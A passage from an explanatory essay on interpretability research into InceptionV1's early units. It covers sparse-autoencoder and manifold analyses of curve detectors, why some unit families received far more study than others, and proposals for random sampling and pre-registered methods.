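For the curve detectors, she repeated the 2020 tests with drawn curves. Some of the learned directions closely match the known units. Others respond most strongly at orientations that fall in the gaps between those units, so they are candidates for the family's missing members.

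A direction that peaks in a gap doesn't by itself show that the network represents a separate feature there. Suppose two curve units respond as $\cos\theta$ and $\cos(\theta - 60°)$ to a curve at angle $\theta$. Their sum is

$$\cos\theta + \cos(\theta - 60°) = 1.73\,\cos(\theta - 30°),$$

which peaks halfway between them. Such a direction exists wherever neighbouring units have broad enough tuning curves. The autoencoder adds some evidence, because it learned its directions from photographs without being given any angles to look for. But it would also gain from a direction in the gap if curves at all angles are common in photographs and the layer represents them along a continuum.

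Gorton also examined unit 359 in mixed3b, one of the double curve units. It divides mainly into three directions, one for each of the two curves it responds to and one that still responds to both. She suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double curve direction fell, while those of the two single-curve directions grew.

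This is expected if two separate curve features share a unit. It also shows that the answer depends on $\lambda$, and nothing in the network determines the correct value. Choosing $\lambda$ is easy here because people already know what a curve is. For an unfamiliar feature, a researcher would have less reason to prefer the decomposition with the larger penalty.

Gorton presents all of these as examples. She thinks they are representative of a more general trend but does not defend this systematically. She does not report what share of the directions people can interpret or what share of the uncategorised units the method explains.

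### Features spread across branches

Gorton limited two of the autoencoders to single branches because she expected each feature to stay in the branch with the most suitable kernel size. She later trained autoencoders on all branches of mixed3b together and found that superposition across branches was much more significant than she expected. Some directions have as much as 80% of their positive weight in the 5×5 branch, others have almost none there, and many seem to be spread across branches. The original directions remain valid, but an autoencoder trained on one branch misses features that combine units from several.

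Curve detectors are among the directions most concentrated in the 5×5 branch. This agrees with the 2021 finding of Voss and colleagues that InceptionV1's branches specialise, as with curve and boundary detectors in mixed3b. It also makes curve detectors, the best-studied family, unusually well suited to unit-by-unit study within a branch.

An even spread across units gives a baseline for these percentages. The 5×5 branch has 96 of mixed3b's 480 units, so a direction with equal weights on every unit would have 20% of its squared length there, and therefore $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 45%, of its length. A share of 80% is well above both figures, but a share of 40% would indicate concentration if it refers to squared length and an almost even spread if it refers to length.

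This ambiguity affects the follow-up on later layers. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied mixed4a to mixed4e, the five layers after the early ones. A *k-sparse autoencoder* keeps the $k$ largest activations at each position and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. Bozoukov used $k = 32$, with 16 times as many directions as units, and chose this type partly to reduce the number of "dead" directions, which almost never activate and can make up most of the directions in an ordinary autoencoder.

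In the 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c, Bozoukov found directions for animals in particular poses or parts of the image. In mixed4d, the 5×5 branch had directions specific to particular species, while colour directions were largely in the 1×1 branch. A 1×1 branch makes sense for colour, since detecting a colour doesn't require comparing neighbouring positions.

Like Gorton, Bozoukov argues from examples. Bozoukov treats one mixed4c direction as specialised because about 40% of its norm lies in the 5×5 branch. That branch has 64 of the layer's 512 units, so a direction with equal weights on all units would have 35% of its length there. If the 40% figure is a ratio of lengths, it is weak evidence of specialisation.

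### Finding families by transforming the image

Finding more directions doesn't sort them into families. Two curve detectors whose orientations differ by 90 degrees can consist of entirely different units, so their directions may have nothing in common. Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) solves this by giving the network several transformed versions of each image.

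She used 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, of both the original image and its mirror image, for a total of 32 versions. A *group crosscoder* receives mixed3b's activations for the original image and predicts the activations for all 32 versions at the corresponding positions. Each of its learned directions therefore has 32 segments of 480 numbers, one for each version. A segment describes how the layer responds when the feature is rotated or reflected in that way.

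To see why this helps, take four curve units $u_0, u_1, u_2, u_3$, spaced 90 degrees apart, and only four rotations. The direction for the first curve has the segments $(u_0, u_1, u_2, u_3)$, because each rotation moves the response to the next unit. The direction for the second has $(u_1, u_2, u_3, u_0)$. Compared as they stand, the two have a cosine similarity of zero. Move the segments of one by one place and they are identical. Gorton defines the similarity of two directions as the best match over all such rearrangements $g$:

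$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\,\cos(d_i,\, g\,d_j).$$

This automates the comparison Olah and colleagues made by hand, but it compares responses instead of rotated weights. Gorton plotted the directions on a two-dimensional map that places similar ones close together, and they formed clusters that largely correspond to the families in the survey. Some clusters were ordered internally, such as one that ran from angular corners to rounded divots. The boundaries between families were less clear on a similar map of an ordinary autoencoder's directions.

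Comparing a direction's segments with one another shows its symmetry. A curve direction's segments match only after a full turn, while a line direction's segments also match at 180 degrees. A researcher can identify the symmetry from the learned numbers without judging whether two optimised images look alike.

Gorton named the clusters by eye, and UMAP, the method that produced the map, can exaggerate gaps between groups. The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder also changed both the autoencoder and the similarity measure. The ordinary autoencoder's map used plain cosine similarity, which doesn't remove differences in orientation, so some of the clearer separation may come from the similarity measure. Gorton describes an earlier approach that could test this by recording how an ordinary autoencoder's directions respond to every version of each image, then rearranging and comparing those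 responses in the same way. She doesn't report results from it.

The researcher also has to choose the transformations in advance. Rotations and reflections can't turn a detector for blue beside yellow into one for red beside cyan, although the survey groups them together. Gorton suggests adding changes of hue and scale. Very fine texture may also cause problems, because 12 of the 16 rotations need interpolation, which tends to blur the finest stripes.

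### One block for every curve

In June 2026, Fel and colleagues challenged the idea that curve detectors are separate features. They argue that InceptionV1 represents a curve's orientation on one continuous structure, a *manifold*, and that both the units and the autoencoder's directions are slices of it.

Their method, the *block-sparse featuriser*, groups directions into blocks. It approximates the activations as

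$$x \approx \sum_{g\,\text{active}} z_g D_g,$$

where $D_g$ is a block of several directions and $z_g$ lists how much of each is present. In the version they applied to curves, the directions within a block are perpendicular, and only a fixed number of blocks, those with the longest $z_g$, may be active at once. The restriction applies to the number of blocks, so any mixture within an active block is free. A block of two directions can represent every point on a circle equally cheaply, whereas an ordinary autoencoder gains from having a separate direction for each part of the circle.

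Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 directions. One block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. They recorded its contribution to the activations, $m(\theta)$, as the curve turned through 360 degrees, and split it into Fourier modes:

$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{\omega \ge 1}\big(p_\omega \cos\omega\theta + q_\omega \sin\omega\theta\big).$$

Mode 1 goes through one cycle per full turn and distinguishes all orientations. Mode 2 repeats after 180 degrees, so it is the same for a curve and its opposite. Mode 3 repeats after 120 degrees. These three modes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, 89% in total.

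Any periodic response can be written as a sum of Fourier modes, so some variance in the higher modes proves little. Fel and colleagues therefore ran a null baseline. They kept only mode 1 of the block's input response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal power, and passed the result through the same block. The table gives the percentage of variance in each mode. The last row is calculated for a hypothetical set of separate units.

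| Response | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response to curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| The block's contribution | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Null: mode 1 only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Null: mode 1 and noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Invented separate units | 43.4 | 30.1 | 16.4 | 7.0 |

Modes 2 and 3 are 470 and 314 times the noise baseline. This is good evidence that they reflect a regular response to orientation rather than noise or an artifact of the block.

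The baseline doesn't test the alternative that matters most here, which is a set of separate curve detectors. The noise varies independently from one angle to the next, so its power spreads over hundreds of modes. Real tuning curves are smooth and concentrate their power in the first few. Suppose every unit has the same bell-shaped tuning curve, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ radians, centred on its own preferred angle. Each unit is a separate axis, so the share of variance in mode $\omega$ is proportional to

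$$e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2}.$$

A standard deviation of 20 degrees gives the last row of the table, which is close to the raw response. Separate detectors would also pass the null test. The modes describe the shape of the tuning curves, and they would appear whether the network represents orientation as one variable or as a set of detectors.

The size of the block raises a similar doubt. Fel and colleagues point out that 16 directions are far more than a circle needs, and they chose that number to see how many the block would use. But 16 directions are also enough to contain the separate axes of all ten known curve units. A block that contained them would be active at every orientation simply because at least one of those units usually is.

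### Whether the method creates the structure

Sparse autoencoders can divide a continuous structure into pieces. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained them on points from a circle, so the true structure was known. Whether an autoencoder had 4, 8 or 24 directions, each direction covered an arc of the circle. With more directions, the arcs were shorter and the loss was slightly lower. Someone who saw only the 24 directions might have reported 24 separate features instead of one circle.

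This tiling stopped when the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, as they would if a feature could be faint or strong. The loss then levelled off at about two directions per dimension, or four for a circle. Rectification may explain this. A direction that activates when $w\cdot x$ exceeds 0.9, with $w$ of length 1, covers 26 degrees on either side of its centre at a radius of 1. At a radius of 2 it covers 63 degrees, and at 0.5 it never activates, so it can't cover the same narrow range of angles at every strength.

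Curves in photographs vary in contrast, which makes the second case more realistic. Gorton found narrowly tuned directions that fill gaps in InceptionV1, whereas an autoencoder might be expected to learn only a few broad directions if orientation were a plain circle. Separate detectors would explain this finding, but a circle that bends through extra dimensions, as the higher modes imply, might explain it too, since Michaud and colleagues say they are unsure how such "ripples" would affect the result.

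They also looked at InceptionV1 directly, using 7,680 directions for mixed3b. A meaningful fraction of these had a near-duplicate pointing almost the same way, as tiling would produce. But the penalty hardly discourages exact copies, so the duplicates may just be redundant. Either way, the number of directions for a pattern doesn't reliably show how many things the layer distinguishes. Tiling can also crowd out other features. In a simulation with one common manifold and many rarer features, an autoencoder with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

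*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined the same problem in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, where concepts such as years and temperatures form curved structures. All five types of autoencoder spread each structure over more directions than it had dimensions. Many of these directions responded to a limited range, such as one decade, and overlapped with others. A low reconstruction error therefore did not guarantee that the individual directions matched the structure.

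They then tried to reassemble the pieces by looking at which directions are active together. Their model gives each pair a coupling, which is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after adjusting for how often each is active. Strong couplings of either sign identified directions for the same concept, but similarity between directions did not. Applied to InceptionV1, this method might find families without anyone having to choose the transformations in advance. It couldn't show whether the members of a family are slices of a continuum, though, because separate detectors for different angles at the same position would also tend to exclude each other.

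Units have an advantage over both alternatives because the network rectifies each unit separately, so they are not an arbitrary choice of axes. The ten curve detectors also have their own weights, which follow a rotation rule that researchers could use to rebuild them, and this is hard to dismiss as an artefact of later analysis. However, the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of units, so it can use a direction, or part of a block, as easily as a single unit.

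The best choice of what to sort may differ between families. Directions describe unit 44 better than any single label does. For curves, all three views include the family but differ on its members, so the survey's grouping is more reliable than its count of ten. A block is close to a mathematical version of such a family, with orientation represented by a coordinate instead of a list of units.

Artificial activations with a known structure would be a good way to compare the methods. Fel and colleagues ran such a test with a mixture of single directions and curved manifolds. The block method recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each component, compared with about 53% for an ordinary autoencoder. But the data matched the block method's assumptions, and the test did not include a ring of separate detectors with overlapping tuning curves. If the method also produces one continuous block for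 such a ring, its result on InceptionV1 can't distinguish a continuous manifold from a set of separate detectors.

Retraining the autoencoders from different random starts would test whether the layer has separate curve features at particular angles. If it does, each run should find the same angles. If the curves form a continuum, many sets of slices work about equally well, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, so the angles could shift from run to run. Retraining the block method with 2, 4 or 8 directions per block would similarly show whether the curve family stays together when a block has too few directions for ten separate axes.

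*Description length* could put all three on a common scale. It is the number of bits needed to record a layer's activations to a given accuracy, including which components are active, their strengths, the remaining error and the learned directions. Choosing 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, whereas choosing 40 active directions out of 4,000 takes about 319, so blocks save bits if their directions occur together. Fel and colleagues found that blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions in DINOv3, a recent vision model, with the best size generally between two and four. They didn't report the comparison for InceptionV1, and the best blocks in DINOv3 are much smaller than the block that covers InceptionV1's curves.

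None of these tests shows what the network itself uses. Finding that out requires changing its activations. Fel and colleagues suggest that units whose responses repeat every 180 degrees read mode 2 of the curve block. If so, removing only that mode from InceptionV1's activations should weaken those units' responses much more than the responses of units that distinguish a curve from its opposite. If both weaken about equally, the modes are probably just a convenient way to describe a set of separate detectors.

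## Why some families have been studied far more than others

Researchers have measured how InceptionV1's ten curve detectors in mixed3b respond, traced their connections, rewritten their weights by hand and, since 2024, decomposed them in two new ways. Most of the network's other early units haven't been studied this closely. According to the 2020 survey, some units got whole articles while many received only "a few minutes of cursory investigation".

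### How uneven the attention is

For each family, the table shows how many studies a literature search found with that family as a main subject. Where the table lists "None found", a study may still exist, perhaps under another name.

| Family | Dedicated studies found | Other work that touches on it |
|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | 4 | A showcase example for Olah and colleagues |
| High-low frequency detectors | 2 | Recordings from mouse cortex |
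| Colour units | At least 4, on colour tuning in whole networks | The blur experiment on AlexNet, as a limitation |
| Hatch textures | None found | A group in Dey and colleagues' sorting of conv2d1 |
| Brightness gradients | None found | One learned direction in Gorton; shading units in Entezari and Bair |
| Lines that spread apart | None found | A wiring example in the work on rotated weights |
| Fur precursors | None found | An AlexNet unit for fur in Entezari and Bair |
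| "Other" units | None found | Unit 44, which Gorton split into several directions |

Two of the four curve studies, the 2020 one on responses and *Curve Circuits*, are about the detectors themselves. The other two, by Gorton and by Fel and colleagues, use the detectors mainly to try out a new method. Distill, the online journal that published the first two, announced a series of three, but the third did not turn up in the search. The count of two for high-low frequency detectors is correct only if AlexNet's blur-contrast boundary units belong to the same family.

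The 10 curve detectors and 15 high-low frequency detectors make up 2.4% of the 1,056 units in the survey. The group that studied the curve detectors expected to need a week but spent months. If that took 500 hours, studying all 1,056 units as closely would take about 53,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work for one person. By comparison, spending five minutes on each unit would take 88 hours in total.

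In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. If coverage means understanding quite well, the team understood about 845 early units and about a quarter of the units in later layers. The 845 includes units that someone studied for weeks as well as units that someone looked at for five minutes.

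### Why curves and changes of frequency came first

Olah and colleagues explained that they studied curve detectors to address a dispute about whether the units of a network detect anything that people can describe. Almost everyone accepted that some units detect edges, but many doubted that others detect ears or faces. Curve detectors lie between these two cases, so strong evidence for them might persuade a sceptic who already accepts edge detectors.

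Curves are an obvious thing for a vision system to detect, so success in understanding curve detectors might show only that people can understand the units they already expect. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, high-low frequency detectors were worth studying because nobody would have predicted them.

Researchers therefore picked one family because it was intuitive and the other because it was unintuitive. Each reason makes sense, but together they could justify almost any choice, so they don't explain why hatch or fur units were left out. Unlike many other families, each of these two consists of rotated copies that together cover a full circle, which makes for a clear result. This may have influenced the choice, but that is an inference.

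The later curve studies have a simpler explanation. Gorton writes that the existing literature made curve detectors a "natural target" for learning how sparse autoencoders behave. A new method is easiest to judge where people already know roughly what it should find. Gorton could reuse the drawn curves from 2020, whereas someone who tried the same method on fur precursors would have had no tuning curves to compare with. A family that is studied early therefore attracts more study, even if nobody thinks it is especially important.

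### Explanations for the gaps

*The stimulus is easy to draw.* The 2020 curve study gives this as one of its reasons, and also points out that the units are only a few layers from the pixels. Curves need few parameters, mainly orientation and radius. Ease may help to explain the neglect of fur precursors, since nobody has a short formula for fur, and of "other" units, for which nobody knows what to draw. It can't explain the neglect of brightness gradients, whose stimulus is simpler than a curve:

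$$I(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2} + k\,(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction in which the image gets brighter and $k$ is how steeply it brightens. A hatch pattern is the sum of two gratings at right angles. Both patterns would take minutes to program, but the search found no dedicated study of either family. Perhaps detectors for gradual shading have received less attention because finding one would not surprise anyone or settle a dispute, but the search found no source for this explanation.

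Some families have been studied more because neuroscience had already named the cell type. Entezari and Bair openly give this as a motive, and their blur experiment copied one on macaques. Research on colour units also took its idea of opponency from physiology. I infer a similar influence on curve detector research. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* mentions that physiologists had already found curve detectors in animals, but as a reason not to be surprised by them in networks.

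High-low frequency detectors are the main counterexample. Neurons that respond to texture boundaries were already known, but the Distill group did not start from them. In 2020 Olah and colleagues reported that some neuroscientists thought these detectors might be a feature that people would find in networks before finding it in brains. AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026) later reported the mouse neurons with two-part receptive fields. These neurons match the detectors only loosely, but researchers had studied the detectors in networks without first having a name for them from physiology.

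Entezari and Bair skipped AlexNet's first layer "because it is trivial". Its kernels can be viewed directly, so testing it with blurred shapes would have added little. The first layer has had less testing with stimuli, but it has had more attention overall than any other layer, including several theories of why its filters form. The first layer's apparent triviality doesn't explain the neglect of the families in the table, since most of them appear in the second layer or later, where the weights can't be read as pictures.

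A stated limitation of the blur experiment is that its grey shapes can't drive colour units well. They drove the achromatic half of AlexNet's second layer to more than 33% of the average maximum that photographs produced, and the colour-sensitive half less strongly. Unit 164, for example, responds best to a boundary between a bright greenish region and a dark reddish one. The sharp grey shapes only suppressed it, and its response rose towards zero as the shapes became blurrier. Its highest response therefore came at the heaviest blur, although Entezari and Bair say it would not be useful to call the unit blur-selective.

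A researcher who used only grey images could easily misclassify or overlook colour units, but this can explain only some of the gaps in the literature. Vision scientists built colour stimuli and studied colour units anyway, while hatch and brightness-gradient units had no study of their own, even though grey images should drive them well.

Some units are probably in the "other" group because they are polysemantic, which Olah and colleagues call a major challenge for their approach. Sparse autoencoders have since made polysemanticity a reason to study a unit. But the polysemantic unit that Gorton presented as her most striking example, a double curve unit, was related to the family that was already best known.

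*The pattern has no short name.* Many of the survey's mixed3b units have no simple description. Researchers may have avoided them for this reason, but that is an inference. Names are easy to invent, as "high-low frequency detector" and the survey's new use of "evolute" show, and having ordinary names did not lead to studies of "hatch" and "fur". A missing name matters more for finding research than for doing it. A search for "high-low frequency detectors" would miss the work of Entezari and Bair, who called theirs "blur-contrast boundary units". Some entries may be marked "none found" for the same reason.

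*Attention moved to language models.* This is also an inference, though the dates partly support it. The Distill articles on early vision appeared in 2020 and 2021. When Gorton returned to InceptionV1 in 2024, she described her work as applying a method that had since succeeded on language models. A shift of interest can explain why nobody filled the gaps after 2021, but not how they arose, because by January 2021 curve detectors already had two articles and high-low frequency detectors had one, while fur precursors appeared only in the survey.

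The best explanation for the pattern in the table is that researchers deliberately chose the first families to win an argument about whether units are meaningful, and later researchers found it convenient to return to units that others had already measured. No single obstacle explains the whole pattern, but the obstacles do explain particular gaps, such as the blur experiment's poor coverage of colour.

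### What selected units can say about the rest

Olah and colleagues claimed that the typical unit, or in some cases a combination of units, is understandable. The well-studied families support this claim less than the number of experiments on them suggests. Suppose all 25 curve and high-low frequency detectors count as understood. If someone had drawn them at random from the 1,056 units, the result would be strong evidence that at least 89% of the units are understandable, because with a lower share, 25 successes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty ($0.887^{25} \approx 0.05$). But researchers chose these units, so on their own the 25 successes show only that at least 2.4% of the units are understandable.

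The general claim also rests on thousands of hours spent looking at other units, mostly briefly, so its strength depends on how reliable a brief look is. The group that studied the curve detectors argued that brief looks usually suffice, because they had understood the basics of that family at first glance and months of work confirmed it. High-low frequency detectors are a counterexample, since Olah and colleagues say these units confused them at first. Two families checked in depth are too few to estimate how many of the survey's labels closer study would confirm.

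Even within the curve family, the researchers labelled photographs for only one detector, unit 379, because hand-labelling was so slow. It is reasonable to extend the result to the other nine detectors because their weights approximately match after rotation. The same reasoning does not apply to a fur precursor or an uncategorised unit, because they have no similar match with the curve detectors.

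Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that pictures of single units encourage three assumptions that researchers seldom test: that the picture represents everything the unit does, that the unit is responsible for a definite part of the network's behaviour, and that the unit is typical of the network. They warned that inspecting examples by eye invites cherry-picking, intended or not, and that an attractive picture can make people feel they understand a unit even when the picture misrepresents it.

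The curve research largely addressed the first concern by using weakly activating photographs and drawings that could have proved the description wrong. The survey let readers view the 50 strongest connections of any unit, partly to guard against cherry-picked weights. These precautions prevent a biased choice of evidence about a unit, but not a biased choice of which units to study.

Leavitt and Morcos also consider the existence of a selective unit weak evidence about how a network works. They use curves to illustrate a stronger hypothesis. If single curve units matter, removing them should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and removing the more selective ones should lower it more. If the network relies on combinations of units instead, removing a combined direction for curves should lower accuracy more than removing any single unit.

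Fur precursors, which researchers have neglected, may suit this test better than curve detectors do. Nearly every photograph contains curves, so it is hard to find images that removing curve detectors shouldn't affect. Fur is common in some ImageNet categories, including about a hundred breeds of dog, and absent from most vehicles and tools. If fur precursors help detect fur, as their label implies, removing them should lower accuracy much more for dogs than for trucks.

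There is also little reason to assume that the best-studied units are the most important. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the field with neuroscience, where researchers first studied strikingly selective neurons and later asked what whole populations compute. They recommend treating the choice of what to study (a unit, a direction or a circuit) as a hypothesis to test. A method can give clear results for units even if the network is not organised by units.

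That choice affects any statement about how much of a network people understand. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that *feature* can mean a single neuron, a direction, an element learned by a sparse autoencoder or a part of a circuit. Olah's 80% is a share of units. Gorton's autoencoder for part of mixed3b has eight times as many directions as that part has units, so the same percentage of directions would be a different claim.

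### Sampling units at random

Reviews of the field continue to raise concerns about selected examples. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that a narrow scope can produce "cherry-picked" achievements that don't demonstrate that anyone understands a neuron. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) describes the problem in terms of samples and populations, since researchers study a few particular language models and then make claims about models in general. The early units chosen for study in InceptionV1 may not represent their layer, and InceptionV1 may not represent other classifiers. Finding high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet and ResNet helps only with the second concern.

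Random sampling would show roughly what share of the early units can be understood. A researcher could have a computer draw 50 of the 1,056 units before looking at any of them, then study each for the same length of time. If 40 turned out to be understandable, the estimate for all the early units would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. This would directly check Olah's figure. At five hours per unit, it would take 250 hours, which is probably less than the curve detectors alone took.

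We would learn little about small families from a plain random sample. A sample of 50 units would include, on average, about 23 from mixed3b but only three from the first layer, and would have a 60% chance of including none of the ten curve detectors. Drawing a set number from each layer, or from each of the survey's families, would fix this, as long as the final estimate weights each group by its size. The sample also needs to include the "other" units, since excluding them would automatically raise the success rate.

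The sample also needs a comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several common methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Researchers could therefore mix units from an untrained copy of InceptionV1 into the sample without telling the people describing the units. If those people confidently described 30% of the untrained units, a rate of 80% for the trained ones would be less impressive.

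### Fixing the method in advance

Researchers who sample units at random still have many other choices to make, such as how many photographs to look at and what counts as a match. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how much such choices can affect the result by comparing 7,561 defensible ways of analysing the same model's behaviour on the same task. Two analyses picked at random disagreed 73% of the time about which part of the network was responsible or how concentrated the responsibility was. The most common conclusion, at 41%, was that early layers were responsible, followed by late layers at 28%.

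Those were claims about circuits behind a whole behaviour, which are probably less stable than a claim that one unit detects curves. Still, a researcher who is free to choose the analysis afterwards could often choose the answer too, and other people might not be able to tell. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied explanations of how an input would have to change for a model to decide differently. It found that cherry-picking can be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even for someone with extensive access to the process. Repeating the published procedure can't reveal which alternatives the researcher tried and left out. The paper recommends setting rules before the work begins.

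For early units, such rules might require the researcher to describe a unit from one set of photographs, use the description to predict which photographs in a second set will activate it, and report the score whatever it is. A second person would describe the same unit independently. A random subset of the survey's units would be enough to estimate how often two people agree. The rules would also have to define when a unit counts as not understood, so that failures appear in the results.

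### Automated description

Software could examine all 1,056 units with equal effort. Network Dissection already does this, but only with a fixed list of concepts. Newer systems give a language model examples that activate a unit or learned direction and ask it to write a description. These systems are not limited to a list, but they reintroduce a form of the selection problem because the description depends on which examples the model is given.

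In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), five random draws of examples for one learned direction in the language model Apertus-8B led to five descriptions, including "Biographical information, often including names" and "Specific names, places, or technical terms". One of the scores used to judge them ranged from −0.47 to 0.53. A single run could therefore have produced a fairly good description or a useless one.

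Image units may be easier or harder to describe than this direction. In either case, running the system several times and publishing the spread of scores would show which descriptions are stable. People could then check a random sample of the stable ones and spend most of their time on units whose descriptions differ between runs. That would direct close study to poorly understood units instead of the best understood ones, which researchers have mostly returned to so far.
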